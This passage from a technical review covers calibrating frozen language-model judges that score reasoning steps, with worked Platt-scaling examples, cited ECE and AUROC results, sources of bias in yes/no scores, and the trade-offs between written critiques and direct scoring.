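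Suppose, as an invented example, that labelled steps scored 0.5 are right 80% of the time and those scored 0.9 are right 95% of the time. The correction multiplies the logit difference between Yes and No by $a$ and adds $b$ to give the log odds that a step is right. A score of 0.5 means a logit difference of 0, so $b$ is the log odds of 0.8, which is 1.39. A score of 0.9 means a difference of 2.20, and the log odds of 0.95 are 2.94, so $a$ is (2.94 − 1.39)/2.20, or about 0.71. With these values, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.60, so a step scored below 0.5 can still be more likely right than wrong.

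Real data seldom fit two points so neatly. The usual method is to choose the $a$ and $b$ that minimise the log loss over the labelled steps,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln r_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-r_i)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. This loss punishes confident mistakes heavily. As long as $a$ is positive, the correction keeps the steps in the same order, which is why the 27B judge's AUROC stayed at 0.940.

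In ProcessBench, 100 solutions contain about 490 labelled steps on average, of which about 65 are wrong, and that is plenty for fitting two parameters. But 100 solutions by a strong solver might contain only a handful of wrong steps, which would make the fit much less certain.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the examples by score and fits a staircase function that never decreases, so it can follow curves that a two-parameter function can't. It needs enough examples to place the stairs sensibly, and it also preserves the ranking, apart from creating ties.

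A well-calibrated score still needs a sensible cut-off. When 87% of steps are right, a calibrated score falls below 0.5 only if the evidence against a step is strong, so a cut-off of 0.5 will flag few steps. *LUCID* reports a similar problem on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Simple statistical corrections, including Platt scaling, either brought the average rating closer to the truth but made the ratings worse at identifying wrong steps, or marked every step as right. The ratings in *LUCID* were right-or-wrong, which gave those corrections less information than a continuous score would.

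### What whole answers add

More studies have measured calibration for whole answers than for steps. The whole-answer figures can't replace step-level ones, but they show how much calibration depends on the model.

Phalod had five small models judge their own answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | Answers right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 0.759 | 0.064 |
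| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 0.886 | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49% | 0.765 | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28% | 0.463 | 0.339 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 0.525 | 0.538 |

Qwen2.5-7B ranks its answers best of the five models, but its ECE is almost four times that of Phi-2. Phi-2 is also the only one its developer released without tuning for chat, instructions or reasoning. This fits what Kadavath and colleagues found about tuned models, but the five models differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. TinyLlama's ECE is 0.538. Scores that are too low can account for at most 0.28 of that, because 28% of the answers are right, so its scores must be far too high for many answers.

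Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found overconfidence. They asked Llama-2-13B-Chat whether proposed answers to science questions were true, and at every confidence level, a smaller share of the answers was right than the probability of "True" implied. They argue that the step scores in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* are overconfident too, because the two methods are similar. But their calibration test used whole answers, half of them right, and the step-level result on ProcessBench shows that findings about whole answers can fail to hold for steps.

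The error also varied widely in their tests. On the science questions, the ECE was 0.132 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.407 for the 7B version and 0.067 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it was 0.397 or more for all three, and the AUROC was below 0.5. Recalibrating those scores would achieve little, since they didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

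A low ECE can also mislead, for example in mathematics. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), five open models solved word problems and then judged their own solutions, with the score rescaled over "True" and "False". GSMHard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

| Model | GSM8K: share wrong | GSM8K: ECE | GSMHard: share wrong | GSMHard: ECE |
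|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.225 | 0.055 | 0.742 | 0.251 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.680 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.299 | 0.285 |

For the last three models, the ECE nearly equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model scored almost every answer close to 1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has an ECE of only 0.062 on GSM8K, but probably just because it gets 94% of the problems right. On harder problems, giving nearly every answer a high score produces an ECE of 0.285.

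The DeepSeek figures probably exaggerate the problem. Ma and colleagues extracted answers with a program that expected a particular format, and they suspect that the model's accuracy was low because it formatted its answers differently. If so, some answers that the model approved were correct but counted as wrong.

Platt scaling lowered the ECE in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.097 to 0.059 on GSM8K and from 0.333 to 0.087 on GSMHard. Isotonic regression usually helped too, but it raised the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K from 0.055 to 0.076, so correcting scores that are already fairly well calibrated can make them worse.

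The fitted slopes are more informative than the improved ECEs. For the Llama models, $a$ was between 0.53 and 0.79, so the correction kept much of the variation in the scores. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSM8K, $a$ was 0.054 and $b$ was 0.46. With these values, logit differences of 5 and −5 give corrected scores of 0.67 and 0.55, so answers get similar scores whether the model strongly favors Yes or No. The ECE dropped from 0.315 to 0.016 because the correction moved the scores close to the model's overall accuracy.

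The slope $a$ was even negative in one case, at −0.30 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, another set of word problems. The correction therefore gave lower scores to the answers the model had approved most strongly, yet the ECE still improved from 0.058 to 0.032. When fitting a correction, it helps to check $a$ as well as the ECE, because a slope near zero or below means that the score is of little use for identifying which items are right, at least in the direction intended.

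Small differences in ECE mean little on datasets of this size. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the estimate is biased, because chance produces some gap in every bin. SVAMP has 300 test problems. If a perfectly calibrated judge spread its scores evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold 30 answers and the ECE would average about 0.06. The bias is smaller when most scores fall in one bin, as they probably do for the Qwen3 models.

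Ma and colleagues also tested a way of asking the question that takes less computation. The standard method builds a new prompt from the problem and the solution, which the model has to process from the beginning. Their variant appends the question to the response the model has just generated, so cached results cover everything except the question. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average, and the ECE was as good or better in 10 of 15 combinations. The variant works only for self-evaluation, because a separate judge has to process the solution anyway. It should also suit step scores, since a program could append the question as soon as the model has generated each step, but they didn't test this.

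### Using a correction on new material

The 27B judge shows how poorly a correction can travel. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 whole answers to MATH problems and used the same two parameters in four other areas:

| Area | Answers right | ECE before | ECE after the MATH correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 36% | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.094 | 0.115 |
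| Following instructions (IFEval) | 50% | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction halved the ECE on the answers used to fit it but raised the ECE in all four other areas. The increase was small for science and large for following instructions, where the average gap grew from 20 to 30 percentage points.

The fitted values were 0.718 for $a$ and −0.799 for $b$. With these values, the correction lowers every score above about 0.06. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.31, 0.8 becomes 0.55 and 0.95 becomes 0.79. So the judge's scores for whole MATH answers were mostly too high, while many of the same frozen model's scores for ProcessBench steps were too low. A correction fitted to whole answers therefore shouldn't be used for steps, or the reverse, even within mathematics.

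Part of the trouble is that a correction absorbs the share of right items in the data used to fit it. Let $\pi$ be that share and $\pi'$ the share in the new material. If right items get the same range of scores as before, wrong items do too, and only their proportions change, then Bayes' theorem gives the new corrected score $r'$:

$$\ln\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

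The share of right answers is 36% on MATH and 50% on IFEval, so the log odds of every corrected score should rise by 0.58 on IFEval. That would undo most of the −0.799 shift. But the share of right answers can't be the whole explanation, because it is almost the same for science as for mathematics, and the correction didn't help on science either.

The effect could be large for steps. In ProcessBench, 86.6% of the labelled steps are right. Suppose someone fits a correction on ProcessBench and uses it on a stronger solver whose steps are right 98% of the time. By the formula, a corrected score of 0.8 would then mean a 97% chance that the step is right. For a weak solver whose steps are right 70% of the time, the same score would mean a 59% chance. The formula is only a rough guide, because a strong solver's mistakes are probably harder to spot than a weak one's.

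Agnihotri and Kapoor used the MATH correction, which came from answers by four older models, on 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B gave to other MATH problems during a training run. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gets 72% of a standard set of MATH test problems right, twice the share of right answers in the data behind the correction. As one would expect, the frozen judge's average score stayed 9 to 13 percentage points below the actual accuracy, and its ECE was 0.141. The company's trained readout also scored too low, but by less. On problems that Qwen3-1.7B usually fails, the readout scored too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right.

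Ma and colleagues tested a different score, the probability of the tokens in the final answer, and found that the effect of moving a correction between two datasets depends on which one it was fitted on. For Llama-3.1-8B, a correction fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.08 with temperature scaling and by 0.21 with isotonic regression, but one fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by about 0.2 with either method. Moving a correction between models could do more harm. Applying Qwen3-4B-Instruct's GSM8K correction to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same problems raised the ECE by 0.46 or 0.66, depending on the method.

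The safest remedy is to label a small sample of the steps the judge will score and fit the correction on those. Ma and colleagues saw large improvements with as few as 50 labelled answers, and harder problems needed fewer because they exposed more confident mistakes. If the solver rarely errs, a random sample may contain too few wrong steps, so it makes sense to label extra low-scoring steps. The fit then has to give those steps less weight, or it will overestimate how common errors are.

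## What biases the score, and can the biases be corrected without training?

Some biases raise or lower all the scores together, and a user can remove them with little computation. Others raise the scores of particular wrong steps, which changes the ranking, and removing these biases takes extra queries or a different judge. Researchers have tested most of the corrections on whole answers, not on reasoning steps.

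| Bias | Correction | Effect on the ranking of steps | Tests on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the proposed step | Compare its score with scores for alternatives | Changes it | Only on answers and biographical claims |
| Lean towards "Yes" or "No" | Subtract a baseline | None, if the baseline is the same for every step | Only as part of a correction fitted on labels |
| Option order | Average over orders | None, if the lean is the same for every step | In use, but without a separate figure |
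| Blind spots in self-evaluation | Use a judge from another model family | Changes it | Only with a correct solution supplied |
| Earlier verdicts in the context | Ask about each step separately | Changes it | The problem appeared with steps, but its effect on a single solution is unmeasured |

### Agreement with whatever the prompt proposes

A step has to be in the judge's prompt to be scored, and its presence there can raise its score. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility and explains that a model with little knowledge of a subject treats the claim in its prompt as evidence. In the paper's example, a model with no knowledge of Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

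They tested Qwen3-8B for this effect with 1,000 trivia questions. The model proposed ten answers to each question and then judged each answer separately, with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rescaled to sum to 1. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the ten scores should add up to no more than about 1. The total often exceeded 1, even after an adjustment for answers that meant the same thing. It was also higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly, as their explanation predicts.

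Their correction divides the score by this total. Let $s_0$ be the score of the original claim, $s_k$ the score of alternative $k$, and $w_k$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$s^* = \frac{s_0}{\max\left(1,\; s_0 + \sum_k w_k s_k\right)}$$

Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to the step "96 / 16 = 6", and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to versions with the results 5, 8 and 12. With all weights at 1, the total is 1.5 and the corrected score is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. Another step also gets 0.9, but its alternatives get 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, so its total is 3 and its corrected score is 0.3. The two steps had the same raw score but have different corrected scores, so this correction can change the ranking, unlike Platt scaling.

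The weights prevent double counting. A small model trained to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another lowers the weight of an alternative that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original claim. These are the results for the yes/no score before and after the correction:

| Judge and material | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
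| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.817 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trivia | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.826 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4.1, hard factual questions | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.644 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-8B, claims in biographies | 0.433 | 0.191 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
| Gemma-3-4B, claims in biographies | 0.527 | 0.123 | 0.683 | 0.726 |

Both measures improved in every row, but the weights were essential. Without them, Qwen3-8B's ECE on trivia rose to 0.358 and its AUROC fell to 0.778, both worse than for the raw score.

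Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use a simpler version without these weights. They go on to train the model with the corrected score, but the correction itself needs no training. It applies a softmax to the scores of the answer $a$ and its alternatives $d_1$ to $d_K$:

$$\text{NormP}(a) = \frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{e^{P(a)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{P(d_k)/\tau}}$$

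Here $P$ is the probability of "True" and $\tau$ is a temperature. A bias that adds the same amount to every $P$ doesn't change the result of this version. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's version removes a bias that multiplies all the scores by a constant, as long as their total stays above 1.

For Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 questions, the softmax version with temperature $\tau = 0.7$ cut the ECE from 0.161 to 0.065 and raised the AUROC from 0.673 to 0.694. At $\tau = 1.5$, the ECE was 0.169 and the AUROC 0.658, both worse than with no correction. The best temperature ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 across four models. Finding it requires questions with known answers, which weakens the claim that the method needs no labels.

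The printed formula also can't have produced all the results. With three alternatives and $\tau = 3$, no score can exceed 0.32. Yet Hedna and colleagues report an ECE of 0.120 at that temperature for Llama-3.1-8B, which got about 65% of the answers right, and scores that low would give a much larger ECE. Their program may have applied the softmax to logits, which have a wider range, so it's worth checking the code before reusing the method.

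### Can a program make alternatives for a step?

Altered versions of a calculation are easy to make. The program keeps the operation and changes the result, so "12 × 8 = 96" becomes "12 × 8 = 98" or "12 × 8 = 86". At most one version can be right, as the correction assumes.

Many steps have no such set of competing alternatives. For example, "let $y$ be the number of cookies" is just as correct as "let $x$ be the number of cookies." A model prompted for a different next step would often produce another valid one, and the correction would lower both scores even though both steps deserve a high one. The alternatives therefore have to contradict the original step, not just differ from it. A small model that compares sentences may also be poor at telling whether two equations contradict each other, and the results without weights show how much the correction depends on that comparison.

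Of the items in the table, the biographical claims are the most like reasoning steps, because each one is a small part of a longer text. But a claim about someone's birthplace doesn't usually depend on the sentence before it. An earlier mistake in a solution can make a step and all of its alternatives false, so the prompt should tell the judge to assume the earlier steps are correct.

Compute is a smaller obstacle. The ten-step solution from the earlier estimate has 50-token steps and a 30-token question, and scoring it with caching requires reading 900 tokens. Scoring five alternatives per step as well raises this to 4,900, and a model also has to write the alternatives, which total 2,500 tokens.

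Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction can only lower a score, because the divisor is never below 1. This is a problem for the frozen 27B judge, which already scored many correct ProcessBench steps too low. The correction might still improve how the judge ranks steps, but the judge's scores would need to be raised afterwards.

### A lean towards one word

A judge may also favour the word "Yes" or "No" regardless of the question. One question alone can't distinguish a bias towards "Yes" from agreement with the step, but asking the opposite question as well can. A judge biased towards the word "Yes" will tend to answer "Yes" to both "Is this step correct?" and "Is this step incorrect?", while a judge that tends to approve steps will answer "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second.

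The standard remedy measures the lean and subtracts it. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) takes the measurement on an input with no content, such as "N/A", and *Batch Calibration* (2023) takes an average over real inputs. For a yes/no score, let $d$ be the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit for a step, and $d_0$ the same difference for the baseline. The corrected score is

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - d_0)}}$$

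Suppose the baseline on an empty step is 1.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.77. For three invented steps, the average difference is 0.93, so the two corrections give:

| Logit difference | Raw score | After subtracting 1.2 | After subtracting 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The correction is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a shift that comes from the baseline instead of from labels. If every step uses the same baseline, the order of the steps stays the same, so the correction can't improve the AUROC. It can still change which steps fall below a cut-off and which solution has the highest product of step scores. If the program measures a new baseline for each prefix, the shift differs from step to step and the order can change too.

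Both baselines have a weakness when the question is about correctness. An empty step isn't correct, so "No" is a reasonable answer and not necessarily a sign of bias. If a judge's logit difference for an empty step is −2, subtracting it raises a score of 0.5 to 0.88.

The average logit difference over real steps depends on both the judge's lean toward Yes or No and the share of steps that are right. For example, an unbiased judge might have a logit difference of 2 for every right step and −2 for every wrong one. If 87% of the steps are right, as in ProcessBench, the average is 1.48, and subtracting it lowers the score of a right step from 0.88 to 0.63. If 98% are right, the score drops to 0.52. When the user knows roughly what share of steps is right, shifting the logit differences so that the average score matches that share works better.

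The bias doesn't always favour "Yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. In the neutral wording, the model chose between two options, such as "Valid" and "Void", while in the yes/no wording it answered whether the clause was valid. In English, the models answered "No" 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral wording, depending on the model. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

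Braun concludes that the models favour the word "No" even when it expresses agreement, because a third wording, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", also produced many "No" answers. The counts don't support this conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times under the neutral wording, but it answered "No" to the "disagree" question, which means the same as that option, only 1,390 times. Braun's percentage appears to show an increase because it compares the 1,390 with the 479 neutral answers for the opposite option.

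In all five models, the English answers moved towards the second option under both wordings, which meant "No" under one wording and "Yes" under the other. This fits a tendency to reject the proposed statement better than a preference for either word. It could also be an effect of option order, because the neutral question always listed the first option first. Either way, the experiment is a reason not to assume that every judge is too agreeable. It counted generated answers, not probabilities, so it doesn't show how large a baseline to subtract from a yes/no score.

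### The order of the options

In a multiple-choice question, an option's position in the list also biases its score. The frozen 27B judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested was biased against the option listed first. Without averaging over both orders of the options, the judge lost 5.4 accuracy points on the PPE benchmark, where it marks whole answers right or wrong, and 8.8 points on RM-Bench, where it compares pairs of responses. Their trained readout lost at most 0.8 points without the averaging.

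Suppose the content of a step gives "correct" a logit lead of 1, and being listed first lowers an option's logit by 0.8. With "correct" listed first, its lead is 0.2 and the score is 0.55. With "correct" listed second, its lead is 1.8 and the score is 0.86. Averaging the two scores gives 0.70, while averaging the two leads recovers the original lead of 1, which gives a score of 0.73. The two methods can differ more when the judgement is more confident and the position effect is larger. With a content lead of 3 and a position effect of 2, averaging the scores gives 0.86 and averaging the leads gives 0.95.

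If the position lowers every step's score by the same amount, both methods rank the steps as a single query would. The bias then matters only because it pushes some scores across the cut-off, and fitting the cut-off on labelled steps would fix that without a second query. If the amount varies from step to step, averaging also changes the ranking. The 5.4 points on PPE could come from either effect, so they don't show how much the ranking would improve. Agnihotri and Kapoor used both orders for their step scores on ProcessBench but don't report how much this helped.

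Averaging over two option orders doesn't always remove position bias from longer lists. The question about the first error lists "no error", then step 1, step 2 and so on, and the second query reverses the list, so "no error" is always first or last. If a judge were biased toward the ends of a list, averaging would leave that advantage in place. Moving "no error" to the middle in some queries would reveal the bias.

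### Blind spots in self-evaluation

When a model judges its own steps, the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake can also keep the model from detecting it. For example, a model that writes "91 is prime" because of such a gap will probably also answer "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct.

Phalod's tests suggest that the score detects some kinds of mistakes better than others. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.886 on school science questions but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA, whose questions often lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. TinyLlama-1.1B had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, meaning that wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. The wording of the prompt also had some effect. Asking Qwen2.5-1.5B to audit the answer raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

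These figures don't show whether another judge would have done better. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were higher when the error was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53, even after a statistical adjustment for lenient judges and for errors that are hard for any judge to catch. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

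The same pattern appears in text. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. It defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60% of a solver's answers are right and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, larger for answers from related models, and largest for answers from other model families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models.

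A second look by the same model adds little, whether because of favouritism or because the model has already corrected the errors it can find, leaving mostly errors it can't. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking, such as "let me check", in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% or 2% for older families.

Part of the problem, however, depends on where the error appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open models the same wrong solutions, either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. The models' rate of recovering and reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in their own turn, so a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in a user's message would recover from about 21% in its own turn.

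This supports putting the solution in the user's turn when asking for a yes/no score, as Gadetsky and colleagues do. The layout that Ma and colleagues tested takes less compute but leaves the solution in the turn where the model wrote it, which could bring this blind spot back. But moving the text won't make the model catch most mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that the models had really made, rather than ones planted by the experimenter. When the same models saw these errors as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Both experiments measured whether a model went on to correct the error, so neither shows how much the score itself would change.

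The nearest comparison for steps is in *Sci-Rho* (2026), a benchmark of science problems with images, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged the steps of GPT-5.4's solutions. The benchmark's main step-level result, a gap between two summary scores, held under both judges, at 13.0 to 20.8 points with GPT-5.4 and 15.5 to 25.0 points with Gemini. But each judge had a correct solution to compare the steps with, which removes most of the risk that a model will miss errors it would make itself. For example, a model that would wrongly call 91 prime can use the factorization in the reference solution.

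Rescaling the scores cannot correct a blind spot, because the judge already scores the wrong step about as high as right ones. A judge from another model family is the simplest remedy that the evidence supports, though Lu and colleagues' judges graded whole answers rather than single steps, and wrote out their reasoning before grading.

Having the same model solve the problem again, without seeing the earlier answer, is less promising. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the new attempt repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. They had more success when they used a disagreement between two attempts to write a narrow, neutral question. A fresh copy of the model answered the question without seeing either attempt, and its answer determined which attempt to keep. For example, if a step gives 12 × 8 = 98 and a new attempt gives 96, the question could be whether the last digit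 of 12 × 8 is 6 or 8.

An early version of this check withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. That helps when wrong answers are common, as they were in these tests, but it could do more harm than good when judging steps, if most of them are right. Suppose 870 of 1,000 steps are right, and a judge accepts all of those and 71% of the wrong ones, the study's average for wrong answers. At the same rates, the check would withdraw acceptance of 22 wrong steps and 105 right ones.

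### Earlier verdicts in the same context

Earlier verdicts in a prompt can set a pattern for the next one. When Gadetsky and colleagues put about 13 solutions in one sequence, uniform labels could score misleadingly high. Their score for a solution is the sum of the log probabilities of its signs. Suppose a six-step solution has its first error at step 3. Without a pattern to follow, the model gives the two correct plus signs a probability of 0.85 each and the minus sign 0.6, for a total of −0.84. If a long run of flawless-looking solutions raises the probability of every plus sign to 0.97, six plus signs total −0.18, so the wrong labelling scores higher than the correct one.

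Gadetsky and colleagues added a mild penalty for such cases and describe it as a weak safeguard. For 13 solutions of six steps each, it takes effect once ten solutions have their error at step 1 or no error at all. If all 13 do, it lowers the average score by 0.49. In the example, the score for the six plus signs would drop to about −0.68, which is still higher than the score for the correct labelling. Changing the penalty's threshold made no significant difference to their results.

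They needed the penalty only to train their own scorer. Someone with a frozen judge can avoid the problem by scoring each solution separately, as they did in their tests. Querying each step of a solution separately also removes the row of plus signs, which can change the ranking because late steps follow more approvals than early ones. To check whether this is worth the extra computation, a user can score the same few dozen solutions both ways and see whether removing the plus signs lowers the scores of late steps more than those of early ones.

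## Is it better to let the judge reason first, or to read a different signal?

A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict usually finds more errors than one that answers at once. But it takes far more computation, and the probability of its final "Yes" or "No" adds little to the verdict. Other signals that need no training take little computation, but most are weak, and some can score only whole solutions. Training a scorer gives better results, and running it takes roughly as much computation as a direct yes/no score.

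| Method | Extra computation per solution | Labels needed | Scores single steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yes/no score | Reading only | None | Yes |
| Written reasoning, then a verdict | Thousands of generated tokens | None | Yes |
| Likelihood of the step's own text | Reading only | None | Yes |
| Confidence in the final answer | Reading only | None | No |
| Probe or trained readout | Little beyond reading | Labelled solutions for training | Yes |
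| PRM that learns from the frozen judge | Reading only, after training | None | Yes |

### What a single pass can't work out

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. The model must produce a direct yes/no score in one pass through that stack. A longer prompt lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of calculations that each depend on the one before.

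Suppose a step contains the incorrect equation 3,847 × 2,916 = 11,217,952. A model could check in a few layers that the last digit is right, because 7 × 6 ends in 2, and that the size is plausible, because 4,000 × 3,000 is 12 million. But the correct product is 11,217,852, and finding the wrong digit takes four partial products and a sum with several carries. If the model writes down the first partial product, 23,082, that number becomes part of its input, and the model can use all its layers again to compute the next one. With 40 layers, a direct answer allows a chain of at most about 40 operations, while writing 200 tokens allows up to 8,000.

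Many errors, such as a dropped minus sign or a miscopied number, are visible in the text without a long calculation. This helps to explain how the frozen 27B judge reached an AUROC of 0.940 on ProcessBench without writing anything. Reasoning should matter most when a single step contains a lot of work.

On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reached a first-error F1 of 37.2 with direct probabilities and 52.2 with written critiques. This suggests that the difference can be large, although the two figures come from studies with different prompts and decision rules.

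### A critique for every step

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) is the usual reference for combining written reasoning with a yes/no score. Its verifier writes a rationale and then a decision, and the score is the probability of "Yes". The verifier is not frozen. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) that it writes only short rationales and judges only whole solutions.

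*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* applies the idea to single steps, without the training. Its judges reason about each step before answering "1" for correct or "0" for incorrect. For ProcessBench, the earliest step marked "0" counts as the first error.

The paper compares this with a single critique of the whole solution, and also with taking a majority vote over several critiques of each step. These are the average first-error F1 scores:

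| Judge | One critique of the whole solution | One critique per step | Several critiques per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.8 | 22.1 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | 60.0 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

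The first two judges are ordinary chat models. The other four are reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through problems at length but not to grade steps. With one critique per step, the final versions of both 32B reasoning models slightly outperform a trained 72B PRM, which scores 78.3.

Much of the gain from judging steps separately comes from more computation. ProcessBench solutions average 7.56 steps, so one critique per step takes about as much computation as eight critiques of the whole solution. With a majority vote over eight whole-solution critiques, the four reasoning models scored 60.9, 77.8, 71.5 and 76.8. Separate critiques scored only 0.8 to 3.9 points higher for about the same computation.

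Critiquing each step separately can even lower the F1 score on easy problems. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 83.9 when it critiqued the whole solution at once and 80.3 when it critiqued each step separately, perhaps because each extra verdict is another chance for a false alarm.

To examine the apparent false alarms, the researchers read 90 solutions in which the 7B judge had flagged a step even though the final answer was right. The flagged step did contain an error in 44.4% of them. The judge was wrong in most of these cases, but it also caught many errors that checking the final answer would have missed.

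These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the paper's direct scorers are all trained PRMs. They also don't show how well the probability of "1" ranks the steps, because F1 on ProcessBench depends only on the verdicts.

The extra computation is easier to establish. The paper estimates computation as parameters times tokens, so for a given judge it depends only on the number of tokens. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, direct scoring with caching required reading 900 tokens. If each critique takes 2,000 tokens, writing one per step takes 20,000 tokens, about 22 times as many, and writing eight per step takes 160,000. The difference in time is even larger, because a model generates tokens much more slowly than it reads them.

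### Judges that never reach a verdict

A direct yes/no score always produces a number. A judge that reasons first may run out of space, repeat itself or forget what it was supposed to do. Khalifa and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking four reasoning models whether solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench contained any error. They then trained the same models on 1,000 sample critiques and repeated the test. These are the results on OlympiadBench:

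| Judge | Unusable replies before training | F1 before | Unusable replies after training | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.4% | 5.0 | 1.4% | 76.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.2% | 44.8 | 1.1% | 73.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.3% | 72.8 | 2.3% | 87.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7.9% | 50.6 | 15.1% | 73.1 |

The F1 scores here are for judging whole solutions, which is easier than locating the first error, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table. Random guessing gets 39.1, and without training, only the 14B model scored far above that.

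Some judges started solving the problem instead of checking the solution, and others got stuck in loops. The 14B model's accurate critiques were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. Small changes in the instructions' wording moved F1 by up to 3 or 4 points.

However, unusable replies can't be the only problem. After training, QwQ-32B-Preview produced almost twice as many of them on OlympiadBench, yet its F1 rose by more than 22 points. The training must have improved its judgement, or at least made it more likely to commit to a verdict.

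More reasoning doesn't always help an untrained judge either. Khalifa and colleagues had judges repeatedly check their own work on 200 Omni-MATH problems. The untrained judge's F1 dropped after 16,000 tokens, while the trained judge made better use of the extra length.

The training needed little data and compute. It used 1,000 critiques written by QwQ-32B-Preview, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict on every step matched the human labels in PRM800K. These critiques covered about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of that dataset, and training the largest model took 4.5 hours on one GPU. Someone who is already willing to spend compute on written critiques and has a few thousand step labels therefore has little reason to leave the judge untrained.

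When one critique covered all the steps, even the trained judges were more likely to reject correct steps after they had called an earlier one incorrect. This doesn't change which step a judge flags first, but it makes the verdicts on later steps less reliable.

### What reasoning does to the probability

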